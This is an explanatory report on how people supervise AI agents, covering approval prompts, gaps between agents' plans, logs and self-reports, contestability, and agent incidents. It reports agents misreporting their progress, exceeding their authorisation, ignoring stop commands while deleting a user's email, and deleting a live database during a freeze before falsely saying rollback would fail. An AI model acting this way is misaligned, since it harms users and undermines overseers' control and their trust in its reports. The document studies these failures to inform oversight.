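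Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the shift may be people changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic reports the two trends separately, so it isn't clear whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt.

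Independent records show that interruptions are only a small part of supervision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. The developers used several companies' agents, though about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. They interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected after another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work, so they objected about ten times as often after the agent had stopped as while it was running. Objecting afterward is good enough for code they can still change, but it is too late if the agent has already sent an email or made a payment.

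Some of the same records suggest that developers are checking the agent's code less. Sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean either better code or less checking. Better code seems less likely because the code in those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves, though the projects may also have differed.

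### Who makes the decisions

Users keep more control over what an agent does than over how it does the work. Anthropic estimated that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This resembles the division between ends and means, though some execution decisions, like choosing the fare in the Lisbon booking, also affect what the user gets.

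People who knew more about their task gave the agent more to do with each prompt and also succeeded more often. Novices achieved success confirmed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Many long delegations therefore come from people with the knowledge to judge the result. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

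Records can also show which decisions people dispute. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 cases in 20,574 coding sessions where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. (Some of these sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat.) In 38% of cases the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted. Nearly half of these misreadings happened because the request left something unspecified. One developer asked for "pagination", meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled.

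The developer noticed that implicit decision, and the study could find only such cases, because mistakes that a developer quietly fixed or never saw left no trace in the conversation. The finding that 91% of visible repairs needed an explicit correction from the user is therefore partly a result of the method. It doesn't mean that users catch 91% of errors.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm agents did under manual approval with the harm they did under its automated check. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. The model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

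Harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under the automated check. The automated check did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either method leads to harm. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions under each method, and 24 in each group were seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged those 24 along with 357 harmless manual sessions and 976 harmless automated ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both methods were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each group.

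The automated check was still optional, so users also chose the method themselves. Those who chose the automated check may have had safer set-ups or different work. In the manual group, standing rules may have let some harmful commands through without a prompt, and those cases would not be evidence of how well people review. The comparison fits the tester experiment's result but is weak evidence by itself.

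### What developers say they check

Many developers who check an agent's code carefully pay less attention to its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

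One likely reason is that a reviewer can examine finished code, but someone answering a prompt has to predict what an action will do. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited agents' actions. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research by Dhanorkar and others, in which developers sometimes relied on checking the final output, gave little attention to action logs and took passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar code was correct. Most interviewees in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* found agents' traces hard to follow, so this kind of spot-checking may be the best many people can manage.

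Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, but under the rule for when to check, people should look more closely when more is at stake. These developers reported the opposite. Those working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than others to approve six of the seven kinds of action without close review. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, and they don't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

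The survey also found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, but reported no more safeguards, such as restrictions on what the agent could reach. This casts some doubt on the idea that experienced users replace approval with other protections. They may have watched the agent more closely instead. Overall, 57% of developers said they watched its output and stepped in when needed, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether these were the developers who gave agents the most autonomy.

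Developers stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). When asked what would make them grant more autonomy, 66% of those who answered wanted more reliable work, and 59% wanted to be able to see what the agent was doing, limit what it could do, or undo its actions.

### Regret after delegating

People can regret delegating a task even when the agent does what they asked. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

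| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students described this as confusing or risky. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions", because they might have wanted to add or leave out something. Users who tell an agent to send an email may therefore still want to read it first.

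Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that users regret what the agent did without their authorisation rather than a mistake in its work. The email task doesn't separate the two completely, because students also rated it the least successful. It also differed from the other tasks in several ways at once, since it was irreversible, reached another person and could affect how a professor saw the student. In the assignment task, which Pochampally and colleagues classed as higher-stakes, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting anything.

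Fifteen of the 20 students wanted better previews before the agent acted. The study didn't offer any, so we don't know whether students would have read them carefully or caught mistakes. The professor and the email account were also part of a test, so students had less to lose than they would in everyday life.

### Letting an AI advise, draft or act

People become more reluctant to use an AI as its role moves from advice to action. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people how three AI advisors answered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for work. The participants then chose which advisor, if any, they would use for new tasks, including apologising to someone and screening job applicants. They turned down all three in 12% of cases when the AI would only give advice, 27% when it would draft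 a message they could edit, and 38% when it would act for them.

The questions about advice and action concerned the same six tasks, so the difference between 12% and 38% is good evidence that the role itself matters. The questions about drafting used other situations, which makes the 27% harder to compare.

In 62% of cases, participants were willing to let an AI act without seeing what it would do. Their choices were split almost evenly among the three advisors, although one of them had always recommended the opposite of what the participant's values implied. Participants therefore made little use of their evidence about which advisor would decide as they would. The tasks were hypothetical, so a bad choice had no consequences for participants, and they might be more selective in practice.

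### What the wider public accepts

Most people haven't yet let an AI act for them without supervision. EY's *AI could increasingly take over decision‑making from humans* (2026) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people worldwide, in which 16% had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention and 10% had used agents to buy products. Acceptance was highest for small, familiar jobs, and 36% preferred an AI that applied discounts automatically at the checkout.

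People are more willing to delegate a purchase if they can set limits. In a survey by the consultancy Accenture, reported by the retail publication Chain Store Age, 32% would let an agent make the final choice within limits such as price and then pay themselves, but only 9% would let it complete purchases alone. A price limit such as "under £600" wouldn't have kept the traveller from ending up with a non-refundable ticket.

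The public is also wary of AI making decisions about people. In a survey of 5,154 US adults, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. The survey doesn't show how much control people want over their own agents, because having an agent book a flight is very different from being judged by an employer's AI.

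How much control people say they want also depends on how researchers ask. In surveys by the logistics company Radial, 53% of consumers said they would require approval before an AI assistant made any purchase, according to Chain Store Age. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 participants about nine tasks each. When participants wanted an AI to do at least some of the work, they described in their own words how it should do the task. They asked the AI to do the task itself in 48% of these answers, and explicitly kept the right to review, approve or make the final decision in only 8.8%.

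The two groups considered different tasks, but the contrast suggests that people welcome a safeguard when someone proposes it but seldom think to ask for one. Wheeler and colleagues also found that people were relatively willing to delegate communication. The Virginia Tech students' reaction to the email is consistent with this, since someone can want an AI to do nearly all the work on a message and still want to read it before it is sent.

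### Wanting control and using it

People who want an agent to ask first may value being able to refuse, even if they rarely do so and don't intend to study every request. The students wanted a say over one email to a professor, whereas Claude Code users can face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, mostly about routine commands. Those users could still want control even though they approve 97% of the prompts.

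Usage records rarely show when people approve something they had said they didn't want, because companies log the click but not what the person wanted beforehand. Yan's experiment recorded both, and people often approved actions that conflicted with what they had ruled out.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 64% often approved some kind of action without close review, so at least 27% did both. Time pressure may be part of the reason. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

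## How an agent's plans and reports compare with what it did

People who approve an agent's actions without looking closely depend on the plan it writes beforehand and the self-report it writes afterwards. The agent describes its own work in both, so researchers compare them with the action log, which the agent doesn't write.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI expects agents to fill in details that the user left out while "carefully controlling real-world side effects" (*Our approach to the Model Spec*).

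The new version limits this freedom. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. For example, an agent that normally pays invoices automatically should ask first if the bank details have changed. In the Lisbon booking, the agent could ask about refunds or write "I've assumed you won't need to cancel." But it would first have to recognise that the user's wishes were unclear.

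According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) notes that OpenAI now lets users override the principle "Control and communicate side effects". Models must still treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

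In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude need not explain why it is declining part of a task, but it should be open about not doing that part.

Neither company promises that its models always behave this way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude might not always live up to the document's ideals, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Users can hold an agent to these rules, but the rules aren't evidence that a particular report is complete or true.

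### Measuring the gap between plan, log and report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' accounts with their actions in 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 actions. The sessions come from an earlier release of SWE-chat, the collection of open-source developers' sessions, and about 83% used Claude Code.

A language model picked out the steps in each plan and the claims in each report. Software then sorted the planned steps, claims and logged actions into six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, organising work, and other. This turned each record into a sequence of types that the researchers could compare.

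Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent plans five steps and takes five actions.

| | Plan | Action log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the settings file (read) | Read the settings file (read) |
| 2 | Edit the program (write) | Edit the program (write) |
| 3 | Run the tests (run) | Look up an error message online (network) |
| 4 | Update the documentation (write) | Edit the program again (write) |
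| 5 | Save the change to the project's history (run) | Save the change to the project's history (run) |

The agent then reports, "I fixed the program, ran the tests and updated the documentation." The types of these claims are write, run, write.

Let P be the plan, L the log and R the report, with |P|, |L| and |R| as their lengths. LCS(X, Y) is the length of the longest series of types that appears in the same order in both X and Y, with gaps allowed. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

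divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

The plan and the log share the series read, write, write, run, so divergence is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

Omission is the share of actions that the report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (number of actions in L that a claim in R refers to) / |L|

Each claim can count for only one action. The claim about fixing the program counts for one of the edits, and the other two claims match nothing in the log, so omission is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

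Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

All three claims appear in order in the plan, but only two types in a row match the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan, and a negative score means it is closer to the log.

These measures miss differences between actions of the same type. In the example, they count the second edit to the program as the planned edit to the documentation, because both are writing. If the travel agent planned to buy a refundable ticket and bought a non-refundable one, divergence would be zero.

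### What the reports left out

On average, reports left out 90.6% of the agent's actions and mentioned about one in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model read each report and list the types of action the agent had taken. They compared this list with the log using an F₁ score, which is twice the number of matching items divided by the total number of items in both lists. The average score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

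These figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim counts for at most one action, so a report with four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. If the language model correctly listed four of the 59 actions and nothing else, the F₁ score would be 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the median of 0.14.

The researchers acknowledge that a good summary has to leave most things out. Few developers want to hear about every file the agent opened. But a good summary includes the things that would change the user's mind, and an omission score doesn't measure whether it does. The travel agent's message, "I booked your trip for £548, within budget," refers to one of eight actions, so its omission score is 0.875. Adding "The ticket is non-refundable" would leave the score unchanged, because it refers to no further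 action. Adding "I looked in your calendar" would improve the score to 0.75, although the traveller would learn nothing useful.

About 63% of the claims in the reports described actions, 32% described outcomes such as "all tests pass", and 5% described something the agent hadn't done. Claims of the last kind may be rare because there is usually little to say, but a user could badly need some of them, such as "I didn't check whether the conference has accepted your talk."

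The log also contained 1,148 commands of kinds that are hard to reverse, such as deleting whole folders. These made up 0.3% of all actions, so a report could leave them all out and hardly change its omission score. The study doesn't measure how often reports mentioned these commands, which would be a better test of whether users learn what they need to know.

Reports left out nearly as much when the work went well as when it didn't. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, so a user can't treat an unusually brief report as a sign of trouble.

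### Do reports drift towards the plan?

Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents dropped about 28% of the planned steps. Departing from the plan was not associated with whether developers later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this to Lucy Suchman's argument in the 1980s that people use plans as a resource when they act, but plans don't control what they do. An agent that learns something from the first file it opens should often change its plan.

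Suchman also argued that people make their actions look planned when they describe them afterwards. The researchers tested whether agents do the same and found that they generally didn't. The median repair score was zero, and only 39% of reports were closer to the plan than to the log. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports were usually closer to the log when agents had followed the plan exactly, and usually closer to the plan when agents had diverged from it most.

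The formulas guarantee part of this pattern. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any series of types that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. Repair then can't be above zero, whatever the agent writes. More generally,

repair ≤ divergence × |P| / |R|

With a six-step plan and a four-claim report, the repair score can be at most 0.25 if one step is missing and 0.75 if three are missing. The researchers found that the relationship remained after they controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but the limit rises with divergence even when the lengths are fixed. They could find out how much of the drift is real by swapping in reports from other sessions and seeing how far the correlation falls.

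When agents left their plans, many of their reports didn't stay close to the log, though they could have, so the finding is still a reason for caution. It doesn't show that agents were hiding anything, because the Repair score compares the order and type of actions. Even an entirely true report can score high because it groups the work under the plan's headings.

### The measure that failed its check

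Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure what a user would most like to know, which is how often the claims in a report are true. They settled about 45% of the claims with simple rules, such as looking for a named file in the log. For nearly all the others, a language model judged whether any logged action supported the claim. To check the model, the researchers judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

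| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Researchers: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the researchers agreed on 55.6% of the claims. They would have agreed on about 45.5% by chance, given how often each answered "supported". Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. In most of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers rejected.

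The model judged that 35% of all claims had no support in the log. The researchers publish this figure but draw no conclusion from it, because the model disagreed with them so often. They rejected 64% of the 99 claims they judged themselves, but that figure can't replace the model's. Their sample included only claims that the rules couldn't settle, and they chose it to cover each of the model's verdicts.

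The measure of omission depends less on the failed check. It uses some of the model's matches, but a model that accepts too many matches makes reports look more complete than they are, so omissions are undercounted. The measures of divergence and repair depend on extracting planned steps, which passed a separate check in which the researchers judged that 138 of the 171 steps extracted by a language model were in the agent's text.

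In two of the rejected claims, the agent reported the result of an action it had not taken. In one, it wrote "All tests pass," but it had only searched through the test files, not run them. In the other, it said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log ended with a command that only displays the project's status.

### False reports that developers noticed

In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, agents misreported their progress in 22.6% of the cases where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Typically the agent claimed too early that something was finished or working. For example, an agent might say it had put a new version of a website online, when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. In more than a quarter of these cases the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for instance by reporting that it had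 met a condition when a required file was missing.

The 22.6% is a share of the problems developers raised, not of all reports, so it excludes both the false reports that developers believed and the true reports.

Misreporting made up a growing share of these problems between February 2025 and April 2026. But developers were raising fewer problems per message, so false reports may not have become more common. For example, if problems fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages while misreporting rose from 20% to 25% of them, false reports would have fallen from 20 to 15 per thousand messages. When Tang and colleagues analysed command-line and code-editor sessions separately, the growth wasn't statistically significant in either group. Misreporting made up a larger share of problems in command-line sessions (27%) than in code editors (20%), and command-line sessions became a larger part of the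 data over time.

The study doesn't independently confirm Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's findings, because more than a quarter of its sessions come from SWE-chat as well.

### Doing more than the user authorised

An agent can finish a task and report the result correctly, yet do something along the way that the user never allowed. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They built 286 tasks, in areas such as travel, finance and office work, from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its authority. Each task specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing and which actions the user had not authorized.

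In one task, the user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult an online forum. In one run, the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then gave the user the correct fix. A user who saw only the fix would think everything had gone well.

The researchers did 6,864 runs with four models at two levels of reasoning effort, using three software frameworks for agents. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and framework. The rate was 19.1% among runs in which the agent finished its task, so users could infer almost nothing from success about whether the agent had stayed within its authority.

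This isn't the rate to expect in everyday use, because the tasks came from situations in which agents were known to have gone too far, and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. But the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

Overall, agents exceeded their authority about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, they did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). They did so about as often when the action caused no direct safety or privacy harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), and that difference could be due to chance. A test that looks only for harm would miss many of these cases. For instance, an agent asked only to compare flights to Lisbon exceeds its authority if it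 buys one, even if the traveller would have chosen the same flight.

Agents that asked the user something before finishing went beyond the instruction in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the framework, the reasoning effort and the kind of task. But agents decided for themselves when to ask, so those runs may have differed in other ways. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went beyond the instruction. Yan found in an experiment that real users approve many such proposals, so asking them would probably prevent fewer of these actions.

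### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A report can describe every action correctly and still give a false reason for one of them. Suppose an agent writes, "I chose this flight because it arrives earliest." A researcher could test this by changing something the reason doesn't mention, such as the order the flights are listed in. If the agent then picks a different flight but still cites its arrival time, the order affected the choice and the explanation left it out.

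Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two 2023 studies, one led by Miles Turpin and one by Tamera Lanham, which found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. The models tested are several generations old, so the studies show that this can happen but not how common it is in the agents people use now.

Users also rarely see much of an agent's reasoning. Only 670 of the 5,851 coding sessions contained any, and the median passage was 40 characters long, the length of "Checking the config before editing files". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this as a sign that the recorded passages are summaries of the reasoning. The summary a user reads may therefore differ from the agent's reasoning, which may itself differ from the process that led to the choice.

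Users can often judge an agent's decision without knowing the real reason for it. The traveller, for example, can judge a £548 fare by its price and conditions. The real reason matters more when the user wants to predict what the agent will choose next time, or suspects that a commission influenced the choice. In those cases, a record of the agent's choices across many bookings would be better evidence than its explanation of one.

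### What a user can infer

A plan is evidence of what the agent intended when it wrote the plan. Agents drop planned steps often enough that a user who needs to know whether a particular step happened should check the log. A skipped step is worth asking about, but it doesn't prove that the result is bad.

A report is most useful when it names something the user can look up. The user can check "I paid £548" against the log and the bank statement. "All tests pass" is only as reliable as the test run it is based on, so the user should look for that run. "I chose the best fare" gives the traveller nothing to look up, because which fare is best depends on what they wanted.

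A report that mentions no problems is weak evidence that there are none, unless the agent reliably mentions bad news. Suppose 60% of fares within the budget are non-refundable, and the agent mentions this 30% of the time when it books one. If the report doesn't mention refunds, the chance that the ticket is non-refundable is still 51%. If the agent mentioned it 95% of the time, the chance would be 7%.

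A self-report can give a user the good reasons that Hardwig asks of laypeople if the user knows how often similar reports from that agent are true. Neither study of coding sessions gives that figure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure failed its check, and Tang and colleagues counted only the false reports that developers noticed. A traveller who might need to cancel should therefore read the airline's own conditions, even if the agent has written that the ticket is refundable.

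## Stopping, undoing and disputing what an agent did

Most research on contestability concerns decisions that an organisation makes about a person, such as refusing a loan, where the person at least knows whom to complain to. It is less clear whom to complain to when a user's own agent makes the mistake. When an agent buys a traveller the wrong kind of ticket, for example, the traveller has given the order, another company has built the agent, and the airline has sold exactly the ticket the agent asked for.

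### What a person needs to dispute a mistake

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses 65 responses that companies, universities, public bodies and individuals sent to the Australian government about its proposed ethical principles for AI. According to the responses, people must first know that a decision exists and that they can challenge it. They then need an explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, a clear way to request a review, and a reviewer who can reach a new decision. Many respondents also wanted redress, such as compensation or reversal. One group wanted to hold responsible whoever has "the power to do something about the problem".

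For an agent's mistakes, these needs come down to five.

| Requirement | In the Lisbon booking | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the mistake | The traveller learns that the ticket is non-refundable | The confirmation mentions only the price |
| A record that the agent didn't write | The action log and the airline's receipt | The log shows a click but not the conditions on the screen |
| A reason the user can challenge | "I assumed you wouldn't need to cancel" | "I chose the best fare" |
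| Someone able to change the outcome | Airline staff who can exchange the ticket | A help desk that can only apologise |
| A remedy | A refund, an exchange or compensation | The airline keeps the £548 |

A dispute can fail if any of these five requirements is not met. If each were met in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would be met in about a third of cases.

The record matters most when somebody else reviews the case. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people need an impartial review within a set time, by reviewers who can see the record without relying on the provider's goodwill. If a company answered a complaint by asking the same agent what had happened, the review would not be impartial or based on a proper record.

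In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a past decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which helps people get a better decision next time. "Tell me if you want a refundable fare" is recourse because it may improve the next booking but does not help the user recover the £548.

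Some reasons are much better grounds for a challenge than others. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined popular ways of explaining a model's decision, such as telling a rejected applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. They conclude that such explanations can reveal that a model goes wrong somewhere among similar cases, but don't show that it went wrong in this one. They identify three kinds of evidence that do give good grounds for reversing a decision:

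- the system used false information about the person;
- it neglected information that would have overruled its decision;
- other models with equally good support reach a different decision.

The traveller could use the first kind if the agent had misread the conference dates, and the second if an email in their inbox showed that the talk was still under review. The third works less well here, because if another good agent chose the refundable seat, that would mostly show that the request was ambiguous.

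Even a well-founded challenge takes effort, and several of the Australian responses warned against leaving all of that effort to individuals. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users by Myers West, in which 230 had appealed against a platform's decision to remove or restrict their content. Many of them found no instructions for appealing or never got an answer.

### What the makers of agents document

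Public documents about agents explain what agents can do far better than how to challenge what they did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

| Feature | Documents that clearly describe it (of 63) |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 |
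| A pause before a consequential action | 6 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo an action or compensate for it | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action and obtain a review | 1 |

The only clear description of how to challenge an action came from general research on designing contestable AI, not from a document about a working agent. Many other documents mentioned feedback or human review without explaining who would respond or what they could change.

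These figures don't show how many agents lack such features, because companies may have complaint procedures that these documents don't cover, and research papers have little reason to describe a refund policy. One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were unusually detailed about how agents run. Still, someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a payment would struggle to find out from such documents what happens if the payment goes wrong.

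Shi and DiFranzo also warn that a detailed trace can take the place of real accountability. It lets a company show exactly what its agent did but leaves the user to prove that the action was wrong, often when it can no longer be undone. The person harmed may not be the user. If an agent cancels a colleague's seat on a shared booking, the colleague may have no access to the trace and may not know that an agent was involved.

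### The inbox that an agent kept deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her real email account. OpenClaw is the open-source agent that the Virginia Tech students used. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." Willison reproduces her description of what happened. The same arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, for weeks according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

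The real inbox was too big for the agent to hold everything it had read. When that happens, agents compress the earlier part of the session so they can continue, a process called context compaction. Yue concluded that the compaction had dropped her instruction. Nothing in her account suggests that the agent warned her about this.

The mistake became visible while the agent was still working, because its commands appeared in the chat. A note on one command described a "nuclear option" of moving everything older than 15 February to the bin, except messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what the agent was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. It stopped only when she shut down all the processes there, according to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta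 AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database (2026) records that it attempted to delete emails. In the posts that Willison reproduces, Yue doesn't say whether she recovered any messages. If the commands only moved messages to the bin, she could probably have restored them, since email services usually keep deleted messages for some time.

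Yue noticed the problem quickly, had a record of the commands, and had every right to stop the agent. But the only control within reach was a chat message that the agent could ignore, so the requirement that failed was the power to change the outcome. A stop button would have to work from the user's phone and act on the software that runs the agent, rather than rely on the agent to obey.

Yue didn't get a reliable reason either. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when she later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." This is hard to reconcile with her explanation that the instruction had disappeared. But her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction, so its answer is poor evidence of whether it still had the instruction while it was deleting. The agent also promised that this wouldn't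 happen again, but a promise in a chat doesn't prevent the next compaction from dropping another instruction.

Yue called her trust in the agent a "rookie mistake". Weeks of success had given her good reason to rely on it with a small inbox, but not with one large enough to trigger compaction.

### The database that could be restored after all

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission and had declared a freeze on changes. It still deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

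Lemkin discovered the deletion only afterwards, so nobody had a chance to stop it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he was still wondering whether the agent had deleted the database between two sessions. He had already complained that the agent was using invented data and false reports to hide faults.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted acting without permission. It also told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, couldn't restore the database because every version was gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already explained that a rollback also reversed database changes.

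Lemkin had the power to use the rollback, but at first his only information about it came from the agent. If he had believed the agent's false statement about the rollback and rebuilt the data by hand, that statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. He told Fortune that he should have challenged it. A product can avoid this problem by showing the available backups on a screen that the agent doesn't write.

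Much of this story comes from Lemkin's posts, and The Stack notes that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, and he called the deletion unacceptable.

In both incidents, the user had set the limit only in conversation. No software prevented the agent from deleting anything before Yue approved it or during Lemkin's freeze. Lemkin posted that he had no way to enforce a freeze on Replit, and reported that the agent broke it again seconds later.

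### When an organisation's AI makes a decision about someone

Suppose the traveller to Lisbon lives in the EU and wants to challenge the £548 ticket legally. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if, for example, the person consents or a contract requires them. It must then at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

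The EU's Court of Justice has read this article broadly. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under a 2023 ruling, an automated credit score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a contract.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what explanation people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied rather than hand over the algorithm, and the parties can deal with trade secrets in closed proceedings, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27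 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

This is a sensible standard for agents too. The traveller has no use for the model's internal calculations but could challenge the statement "I ranked the fares by price alone, because you mentioned only a budget."

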